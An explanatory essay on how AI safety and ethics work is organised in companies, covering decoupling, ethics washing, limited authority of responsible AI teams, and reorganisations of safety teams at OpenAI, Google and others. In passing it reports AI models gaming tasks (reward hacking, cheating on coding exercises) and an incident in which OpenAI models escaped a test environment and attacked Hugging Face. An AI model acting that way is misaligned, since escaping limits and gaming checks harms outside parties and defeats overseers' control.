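# How AI safety and ethics work is organised in companies and governments, and whether it changes what developers do

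## What it means to institutionalise safety and ethics work

Companies that develop artificial intelligence employ people to find out what harm a product might do and to prevent it. Since the mid-2010s these companies have set up ethics teams, safety teams and advisory boards, appointed responsible officers, published safety policies and made agreements with outside testers. Governments have added laws and testing institutes. Institutionalising this work means turning a concern that individuals hold into roles, rules, budgets and decision procedures that remain when those people leave. These arrangements do not necessarily change what a developer builds and releases, and sociologists had found reasons for doubt in other industries long before the question arose for AI.

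The sociological term goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which describes institutionalisation as the process by which practices and obligations take on "a rulelike status in social thought and action". One of its examples is a No Smoking sign, which is meant to stop people smoking but also has legal standing, and a building's owner needs to display it whether or not anyone enforces it.

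### From a worry to a sign-off

Suppose a tester at an AI company notices that a new model gives useful help with growing a dangerous pathogen when asked in a roundabout way. The tester writes to the product manager, engineers patch the model, and it ships a week late. This safety work is not institutional yet, because if the tester changes jobs, nobody will look for the same fault in the next model.

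Suppose the company then creates a post for a biosecurity lead. The concern is now part of somebody's job, and somebody will still hold that job next year. But product teams can forget to call the lead, or call only the day before launch, so the company adds a rule that every new model must go through a fixed set of biological tests before release. The tests need specialists, computing time and weeks in the schedule, and without a budget for them, following the rule soon means only filling in a form. Finally, the company adds a required sign-off, so the model cannot be released until a particular person has approved the results. That person holds a decision right, the recognised authority to approve, delay or stop the training or release of a model. If nobody holds a decision right, the test results are only advice, and a manager with a deadline can release the model despite them.

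Microsoft has most of these pieces. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme in which developers describe their own risk practices, Microsoft says its Office of Responsible AI is responsible for defining "restricted uses" of the technology. The company also commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Review is therefore routine there, but its effect on the company's conduct depends on how many reviews altered a product or kept it off the market, which these counts don't show.

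### Responsible AI and safety

The pathogen test belongs to one of two lines of work that large developers tend to house apart. Responsible AI work deals with the harms of present products, such as unfair treatment, loss of privacy, or decisions that nobody can explain or answer for. Safety work deals with severe misuse, such as help with weapons, and with loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against the intentions of the people running them in ways those people cannot correct. (Researchers sometimes use "responsible AI" as an umbrella for both.)

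Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies only to highly capable models and leaves the rest to the company's broader AI governance programme. Google DeepMind (2025) described an AGI Safety Council that analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence and works alongside a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews the company's work internally. Both councils have "safety" in their names, which suggests that their responsibilities overlap.

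AI safety and AI ethics have different intellectual origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than people could end human life. A 2016 research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into five engineering problems. One was reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Another was scalable oversight, or how to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check. AI ethics came out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, and its researchers concentrated on systems already in use. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal organisation of both fields to the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming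 into practical use.

AI safety and AI ethics have different origins, and this shows in how their researchers diagnose a failure. If a hiring model rejects too many women, a safety researcher will tend to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher will tend to look at the past hiring decisions in the training data and ask whose interests the employer's system serves.

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the separation, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences joined authors from the same field. However, they sorted papers by keyword, and 51% of the authors with two or more papers had used vocabulary from both fields, so the fields are probably less separate than the 83.1% suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,555 papers and classed 95.4%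 as "disengagement", meaning little or no engagement with the other field or with the tension between the two. Only 32 papers counted as "radical confrontation". A paper on bias in image classifiers has little reason to discuss human extinction, so the result suggests separate agendas more than hostility.

Critics of safety work say that it diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is harming now to speculative disasters. Critics of ethics work say that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Inside a company, both complaints become arguments about headcount and launch dates. The two kinds of work also check for different problems. A fairness review will not detect whether a model helps with pathogens, and a model can pass every biological test and still rank job applicants unfairly. Anyone judging a developer can therefore infer little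 about its ethics institutions from good evidence about its safety institutions, or vice versa.

### Formal structure as ceremony

In 1977, Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt departments and procedures to coordinate work, but also because the law, the professions, investors and the public regard these structures as proper. Having them brings legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures work as intended. Meyer and Rowan thought coordination could not fully explain the structures because field research kept finding organisations in which people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspection too vague to coordinate anything. One of their examples was that firms needed safety rules, departments and programmes to escape the charge of negligence.

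An organisation's formal structure stops matching its work because rules that come from outside are general and do not fit many of the particular cases in technical work. Rules from different sources also contradict one another. An organisation that enforced them all strictly would slow its own work and create a public record of its failures, but one that dropped them would lose its support. The stable solution is to keep the rules without making the work follow them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Because inspection could then expose the gap, the organisation minimises inspection and relies on the assumption that its professionals act in good faith. It also states its goals vaguely ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"). Boards and accrediting agencies accept this because taking credentials at face value is easier for them too.

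They expected this most where outsiders find the output hard to judge. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to judge how well a school has educated a graduate. The safety of a language model is similarly hard to judge, because the harms may be rare, may appear late, and may depend on what a user asks.

None of this requires fraud. Meyer and Rowan noted that people inside ceremonial structures often work hard to get good results, and they took no position on whether such organisations serve society worse overall. Decoupling can also start with individual employees. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, attributes part of it to them coping with uncertainty, misaligned incentives and roles with too few resources.

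The sociologist Lauren Edelman added the role of law to this account. Her 1992 article, as summarised in *Organizations and Law* from the podcast Talking About Organizations, describes how the US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, which left employers to decide what the ban meant. They did so by adopting anti-discrimination policies, personnel manuals and training programmes. This is symbolic compliance, which means adopting visible structures that signal obedience to a law, whether or not they serve its purpose. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argued that judges then took up the companies' reading of the law, treating the presence of such policies as a sign of fair practice without examining whether they reduced discrimination.

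*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and proposes that regulatory pressure multiplies ethics committees, governance roles and audits faster than it strengthens anyone's control over deployment. This is still a hypothesis, whereas Edelman could draw on decades of employment practice. The idea is most plausible where a law requires developers to have a safety policy but lets them decide what goes in it.

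### Two kinds of decoupling

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) separated two failures that Meyer and Rowan had treated as one. In policy-practice decoupling, a rule exists on paper but daily work does not follow it. In means-ends decoupling, people follow the rule, but this does not bring about the result they adopted it for. Bromley and Powell considered means-ends decoupling more common and more consequential, and thought the usual picture of decoupling obscured it.

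AI product launches provide an example of policy-practice decoupling. A company publishes principles on fairness and accountability and hires people to apply them. But *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of such workers, found that concerns that might stall a launch were likely to go unaddressed. The paper also cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented. The 80% includes auditors who had only one recommendation ignored, so it shows that the experience is common but not how much advice companies ignore.

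An example of means-ends decoupling is a developer that runs the safety benchmarks its policy requires before every release, and whose model passes each time, although the benchmarks are a poor guide to how the model behaves with real users. The developer has followed its policy, but the public is no safer. Roytburg and Miller report that critics use the term "safetywashing" for this reliance on benchmarks and staged attacks as stand-ins for the values at issue. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics work is especially prone to means-ends decoupling, partly because its outcomes are hard to measure.

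Some policies permit so much that no one could breach them. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) makes this criticism of OpenAI's policy on severe risks, which allows the chief executive to override safety recommendations. OpenAI could therefore release a model against its safety staff's advice and still comply with the policy. An analysis of the policy's wording cannot show how often, if ever, OpenAI would do this.

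The two kinds of decoupling call for different remedies. Inspection and real authority can close a gap between policy and practice. But where people follow a rule that does not achieve its purpose, more inspection may make matters worse. Bromley and Powell found that efforts to monitor such activities make organisations more complex, keep them in perpetual reform and often divert resources from their core goals. This makes a developer's frequent rewriting of its safety policy hard to interpret. Microsoft expects to revise its frontier framework significantly as the science advances, which is sensible but also consistent with perpetual reform.

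### Ethics washing and Google's advisory council

Ethics washing is the display of ethics or safety activity to gain trust or avoid regulation, without a matching change in conduct. Some definitions depend on motive. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, prefer one based on behaviour, because outsiders can observe a company's actions but can only guess at its intentions. Under their definition, a company that behaves badly but makes no ethical claims is not ethics washing.

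Biddle and colleagues' main example is a council that Google set up in 2019. The year before, Google had published a set of AI principles after staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the US Air Force for analysing drone imagery. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the council on March 26, 2019, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members, all from outside Google, were to consider hard cases under those principles, meeting four times that year from April. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019) reported the same day that the council could not veto projects, though Walker said its reports would "help keep us honest".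 Biddle and colleagues add that the members were unpaid and that Google's research and development teams were free to ignore their recommendations.

Critics immediately objected to the council's inclusion of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose past remarks Google employees described as anti-trans and anti-immigrant. The economist Alessandro Acquisti declined his seat. More than 2,400 employees signed a petition for James's removal, according to the Press Herald. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

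The researcher Ben Wagner called the council part of a trend of ethics-washing, a show for the public and lawmakers that helps companies avoid regulation. Bryson, who had meant to stay on, did not believe that Google wanted the council only for show. It is unclear who was right, because the council ended before anyone could learn how Google would treat its advice. No project needed the council's approval, so none had to wait when it ended. The staff who protested against Maven had no formal authority over contracts either, but Google still dropped the Maven contract.

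Biddle and colleagues use the same comparison to define power. In the theory they borrow from organisational research, a unit has power if eliminating it would significantly disrupt the rest of the organisation. For any team, policy, board or law, the equivalent question is what an AI developer would have done differently without it. The answer is seldom obvious. If a review panel has never refused a release, it may be approving whatever it is sent, or product teams may be fixing their models beforehand because they expect the review. The panel's list of decisions would look the same in both cases.

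## How responsible AI teams work inside product companies

In the technology companies that researchers have studied, the people who look for harm in an AI product usually work on a different team from the people who decide what it does. Responsible AI teams, which may also be called "AI ethics" or "trust and safety", test products and recommend changes. A product manager controls the features and the schedule, and the product's engineers have to make the changes. Responsible AI workers therefore depend on other people to fix the faults they find, and those people usually have a launch date to meet.

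### From a finding to a launch

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who did responsible AI work at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. One, an applied scientist, had worked on the release of a generative AI product. The ethics team assessed how people might misuse the product and wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw this functionality as an exciting feature to sell. In the end, it kept the feature but accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

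So the ethics team did change the product, though probably where the product team had less to lose. The same scientist recalled that for one major launch, the team was told it had three months and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Many concerns stall before anyone argues about them, because an ethics team must first learn that a product is coming and then get access to it. Where no rule requires product teams to share their plans, ethics staff depend on personal contacts. One researcher called this "folk knowledge", and a product manager said that teams sometimes kept release dates secret. One applied scientist's colleagues could not get a test connection that behaved like the finished product, so they wrote scripts to scrape the product's output.

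Unfairness is also hard to measure because companies often lack data on users' race or sex. Some workers used language, region or zip code as stand-ins. The team at one social media company instead measured how much experiences differed across all users, hoping that reducing those differences would also narrow the gaps between demographic groups. However, overall differences can shrink while one group stays worse off.

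Fixing a problem is more likely to disrupt a company's plans than measuring it. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics workers had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them. One team got a fairness metric into the platform its company used to compare versions of a product, but could not make anyone act on the results. Fixing a problem properly may require new training data or new labels for existing data. Interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* said they sometimes had to persuade the product team to pay for this work when nobody had budgeted for it.

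Product teams also tend to ask for advice late, when they have already trained the model and can only patch it. One company introduced a company-wide blocklist before public demonstrations of its new products, which broke other systems. Patches like this leave the underlying fault in the data or the model. In the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, some participants who worked on generative AI said that people inside the company already knew about problems that dominated the news after a release, but the company had not made fixing them a priority.

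Ethics workers may not be the right people to make the final decision. The applied scientist thought product managers should make it, since a model also has to be useful and affordable, and several other participants saw their own role as providing information. Some argued that nobody can foresee every harm, so a company has to learn partly from how people use the product. Leaving the decision to product managers is a problem, though, because their targets usually reward launching.

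### Launch dates, targets and reorganisations

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI workers, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. They found that launch schedules, metric-based goals and frequent reorganisation hindered responsible AI work.

Leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers have to fit any ethics work into that schedule. Interviewees had good experiences when product teams consulted them during design, but late advice led to a scramble. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team, because the company already reviewed its launches and ethical issues rarely surfaced. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

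Many companies expect every team to help raise a "North Star" metric, a headline figure such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for evidence that leaving its AI products unchanged would lose it more money than adding friction to make them more responsible. The intern never saw firm evidence of this, and without it the company carried on as before. When an ethics worker recommended a fairness toolkit, engineers who were willing to use it asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, but there was often no legal standard or clear answer to give them.

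One intern had three bosses in three months. Reorganisation is especially damaging to ethics work because people without formal authority rely on colleagues who know and trust them, and they have to rebuild those relationships when colleagues move. It can also change whom an ethics team answers to. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that some people inside Google worried about the independence of an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people because it was moving closer to the company's lobbyists.

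If no procedure can delay a launch, someone has to object in person and take the consequences. One interviewee, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to have to be the whistleblower if a problem surfaced around a launch, and he saw no protection if he did. He added that the people who have to deliver such news are often too junior to make the decision. Interviewees said the pressure fell hardest on workers from marginalised groups, who often felt most obliged to speak up. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

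### What an ethics worker can offer or threaten

Ethics workers who lack authority over a product team have to make it want a change or fear the result of not making it. The friendlier approach is to present the change as a way to improve the product. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and told them instead, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Ethics work often does improve the product, since a language model that invents facts or insults its users is both an ethical problem and a poor product. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants sincerely regarded ethics as a matter of whether a product works well for everyone.

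The simplest threat a responsible AI team can raise is bad publicity. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that some people interviewed in late 2019 would ask in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", naming an American investigative newsroom. Appealing to the law works better. One participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* advised using the legal department as the arbitrator, because a single lawyer who says that regulation requires a change can override any number of unhappy executives.

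Ethics workers temporarily gain even more power during elections or after a scandal, when companies let them change models quickly and with less negotiation. Some of these changes last. For example, one engineer built a way to tell apart kinds of sensitive content during high-risk periods, and it grew into a broader project.

All of these arguments narrow the work to what the company already has reason to care about. A product manager who worked mainly on fairness said that when there is no near-term legal risk and a fix would seriously hurt the product's results, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." Work on problems that affect few people is also hard to justify. One engineer who wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement met resistance because such a small share of content would not change the product team's main metrics. Elsewhere, legal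 compliance came to dominate the goals of teams that had worked on explaining AI decisions to users and giving them more control. One worker said the team was now doing right by the company, "and not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

Treating ethics as risk reduction can cause harm. If a company blocks outputs that contain certain identity terms, it lowers the chance of an embarrassing answer but also leaves out the people those terms describe. At one company, executives wanted to cut civic and political content across the board to keep the platform entertaining, and an integrity team had to argue that some of it had social value. Ahlawat and colleagues call the overall result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version of a product worth releasing.

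### From volunteers to job descriptions

These accounts date from 2019 to 2023, and the work has become more formal since the earliest. When Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, 11 were volunteering time outside their official jobs and 14 were working on their own. In several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Most organisations acted in response to pressure from the press or regulators.

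People interviewed by Rakova and colleagues said it helped to have internal review boards, a way to take problems to management, roles that reached across product teams, and accountability built into the normal workflow. They struggled when nobody knew whose job the work was, when their performance reviews didn't count it, or when the company rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. The researchers then presented their early findings at a workshop at a machine learning conference. Several groups of participants wanted employees, oversight committees and board members to be able to veto an AI system without the company being able to overrule them. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, so their support for such a veto is not evidence of how it would work.

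By 2023, some of the companies described in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had made ethics review compulsory. One participant described "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part while the process was still optional. With leaders' support, it became a requirement like privacy, accessibility and security reviews. Designated people approved each stage of a release. They required essential changes before launch and let the product team schedule slower ones for later versions. Because product teams expected the review, they had to think about possible harms in advance.

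*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend across 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, some developers discovered bias "by happenstance", and some organisations told staff to respond to public calamities instead of looking for harmful bias. Many studies published since 2023 describe specialised roles, dedicated procedures for fairness testing, and developers who do this testing habitually. Documentation has also become more standard, and some employees' performance targets now include it, although the review cites only two studies for this.

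Training has been inadequate. More than 120 of the studies found that even people responsible for this work often lacked the expertise to do it well. Some developers ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one measured, then used the results to justify their model. Others tried to remove sex bias by deleting the field that recorded sex, which fails if the rest of the data still reveals a person's sex.

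More than 120 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams were short of staff, particularly people with design and policy skills, and had to work to product teams' timetables, so they often had time only for superficial tests. These problems were worse at start-ups, because many were struggling to survive and had no dedicated team. Workers in several studies feared that their reviews were becoming box-ticking exercises.

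Performance targets could add to that problem, because an employee with a documentation target has a reason to finish the document whether or not anyone uses it to change a product. Completing documents that change nothing would be a case of means-ends decoupling. Deng and colleagues warn that the new roles, committees and paperwork could become the kind of symbolic compliance that Edelman described in employment law. They want companies to build the work into launch gates, where a product needs approval to proceed, and to give somebody explicit authority to decide. They also suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Even the prospect of regulation seems to help, since companies often write policies and create posts before a law is in force.

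### What interviews can show about products

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Nine included participants from Asia. The United States is the most studied country by either of the review's conflicting figures, which are about 80% of studies in one place and 38% in another.

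Interviews are good for learning how decisions happen and why concerns stall. Workers at different companies told different researchers over several years that they lost arguments because of launch dates, so the problem is almost certainly real. It is unclear how common the problem is, because the people who agree to talk may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. They also told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges, which invites people to describe them. In 40 hours of observation, they did not watch a product team make a decision.

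Even 120 studies can share the same bias if their interviewees are similar people at similar companies. The apparent progress since 2023 is also uncertain, because the later studies had different participants and may have included more specialists from companies with mature programmes. One study in the review avoids this problem by using interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important, but products may not have changed along with these perceived attitudes.

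Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which has its own responsible AI teams, and all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion. These ties are a reason for some caution about the review's positive findings. The finding that companies under-support this work is less suspect, since it does not make Microsoft look good.

Ethics workers are also poorly placed to report what finally happened to a product. Ahlawat and colleagues' participants could describe their tests and metrics in detail, but many admitted they had little insight into how product teams made their final decisions. Product managers may know just as little about ethics workers. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers from their own networks whether they had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Of the six who replied, only one had. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that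 interviews with ethics workers could overstate how far their work reaches.

Interviews can therefore show that a company has a review and, if someone involved describes it, that the review changed a particular feature, but not that the company's products do less harm because of it. For companies that have built a bias metric into their testing platform, Ahlawat and colleagues propose a more direct measure, which is to count how often the company approves an update that exceeds the limit. This would show whether the metric affects decisions, though not whether users are better off, and outside researchers would need the company's records to do it.

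Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that make predictions, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI. They call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may create different problems.

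## Where safety teams sit in frontier developers

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of their safety work is research that needs a great deal of computing power, and it uses chips that could otherwise train the company's next model. Safety staff therefore have to compete for chips, and they also have the same problems with late access and launch dates as ethics workers in product companies. Where safety staff sit in the company affects how early they learn about a new model, how much computing power they get, and who has to listen to them.

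Developers have kept safety staff in a separate team, spread them through research and product teams, put the whole safety organisation under the head of research, or placed responsibility staff in the department that handles law and public affairs. Large developers often combine these arrangements, and OpenAI has moved between several of them since 2023.

### What each arrangement gives and takes away

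A separate safety team has its own head and research agenda. Its members can work on problems that no current product has, such as how to supervise a model that is better than people at its task. They can also compare results on biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and notice when several modest risks add up to a large one. But they tend to hear about new models second-hand. Unless the team has its own computing power, it has to request more for each large experiment, and executives will weigh the request against a training run they expect to earn money.

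A safety researcher in the group that trains a model sees decisions as the group makes them, and can often fix a fault without persuading anyone outside it. For example, if the model learns to cheat on coding exercises, the researcher can change the exercises before training ends. The group has good reason to devote computing power to this, because a model that cheats is also a worse product. It has much less reason to fund a year of research on a danger that may appear two models later. The researcher's manager, who decides on the researcher's goals and promotion, also has a model to deliver.

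A developer can keep its safety teams intact but put them under the head of research, who also manages the people who make models more capable. That executive can reserve time for safety tests in the training schedule and settle disputes over chips quickly. But if a safety lead wants to delay a model that the researchers want to finish, the same executive can settle that disagreement alone, and the chief executive and the board may never hear about it.

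Safety staff in a legal or public affairs department do not report to anyone responsible for releasing a model. They also work near the company's lawyers, which helps because Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees found that executives give way to legal advice more readily than to ethical advice. But they are further from the people who train models and have a weaker claim on research computing. Their department also has to defend the company in public, so it has a reason to prefer mild findings to alarming ones.

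### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would research how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The commitment was unusually specific, but the team's share of OpenAI's total computing power would shrink if the company secured more. If the total grew tenfold, for example, the team's allotment would be 2% of it.

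According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety that year and replaced the division with three teams. Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Superalignment on systems beyond human intelligence, and Preparedness on safety assessments of the underlying models.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024) and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%. Superalignment had the independence of a separate team and a public pledge of resources, but apparently no way to make the company honour the pledge.

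OpenAI then moved the Superalignment researchers into its main research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, described the change as an alternative to keeping them "cloistered". People kept leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up". This is one former employee's count, and it depends on whose work he regarded as AGI safety, but losing nearly half its people would be severe for any research group.

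OpenAI dissolved another group, AGI Readiness, in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. A colleague who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities left soon after, believing that the same mission was easier to pursue outside the company.

By then OpenAI had also created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, which chief executive Sam Altman announced on September 25, 2024. Its job was quite different from Superalignment's, despite the similar name. OpenAI called it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, according to Data Phoenix, a technology news site. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist".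 OpenAI probably lost little technical safety research as a result, but it did lose a group whose tasks, by Data Phoenix's account, included checking that the company's internal operations were consistent with its mission.

The largest change came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had led alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. In a memo that WIRED's Maxwell Zeff saw, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them in shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. Chen said in a statement that safety needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that same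 week and said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, also left that month. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, followed in August after less than a year in the job. These exits coincided with a wider turnover before OpenAI's expected stock market listing, so they are not clear evidence of a retreat from safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer among those leaving, and one of its sources described the executive departures as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Whatever its cause, the turnover makes safety work harder because the remaining staff have to win the trust of new leaders.

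### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. It shares its name with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy on severe risks. The team's leadership had been unstable for some time. When its head stepped down in April 2025, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that governance work was under an internal Safety Advisory Group, which Agarwal had led for two months. OpenAI hired a new head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, in early 2026.

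In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's subjects, such as biological risk and cyberattacks, to senior staff in other teams. According to the newspaper, OpenAI called this "streamlining". A company spokesperson then said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its first version of the story and said the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

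The two accounts have much in common. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, points out that nobody disputes the division of the work by subject, and that nobody seems to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether several specialists with a shared boss still make up a team. Some of this overlap may predate the reorganisation, since Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, includes preparedness evaluations in the work that Heidecke oversaw as head of safety systems.

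Constantin originally objected that no single team now "holds the whole picture". OpenAI's reply partly answers this, because Jain can see the results from every subject. But Jain also has other safety work to manage, whereas a head of Preparedness could work on catastrophic risk full time. If nobody has replaced Scandinaro, OpenAI has lost a senior person dedicated to that risk, even if it has kept everyone else.

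Critics linked the change to an incident a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and tools. By either account the Preparedness team still existed then, so breaking it up cannot have caused the incident, and having a dedicated team did not prevent it. The incident illustrates why someone needs to assess risks across subjects. The models combined skill at hacking with a failure to stay within set limits, and a specialist in only one of these could underestimate the danger of the two together.

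### Google's responsibility staff

Google has moved responsibility staff both towards its model developers and away from them. In April 2024 it transferred the Responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google's *Building for our AI future* explained that this would put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal's Erin Woo reported, citing an internal email, that Google was moving DeepMind's responsibility unit of about 90 people into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy.

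The unit works on both responsible AI and safety. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises Woo's report, says the unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and leave them knowing less about what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. DIGITIMES also reports a concern that the unit would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

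Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. This may well be true, since a team that sees only DeepMind's work can miss what happens when another part of Google puts a model into a product. But the staff were worried about their distance from the Gemini developers, which closer contact with other responsibility teams does not reduce. The effect of the move depends on whether the unit kept its access to models in training, and that is unclear from Google's answer.

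DeepMind was already losing autonomy when the reorganisation came. On August 5, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) had announced changes at the laboratory in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, including that Demis Hassabis was giving up the post of chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that losing him as chief executive without a replacement meant the rest of the company was partly absorbing the laboratory.

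However, a legal or policy executive had already supervised safety staff at DeepMind. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, a short biography, describes Lue as a DeepMind vice president who oversees its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. Under that arrangement, the safety staff still belonged to the same laboratory as the model developers.

Google had also placed an earlier ethics team, Responsible Innovation, in global affairs. The team worked within the Office of Compliance and Integrity and reviewed projects against the company's AI principles. Although it was separate from the model developers, it had lost its leader by early 2024 and Google was restructuring it, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

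### Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Chinese developers

Other developers publish less about their reporting lines, and what they do publish soon goes out of date. Anthropic has large alignment and interpretability teams within its research organisation, and Leike joined the company to work on alignment after leaving OpenAI. But in 2025 its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, belonged to the policy department. The team did well-regarded technical work there, so testers outside research can still have access to models if the company wants them to.

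Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI sets company-wide rules, and designated people in the engineering and product groups help apply them. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most members to its generative AI group, saying they would continue to support responsible development across the company.

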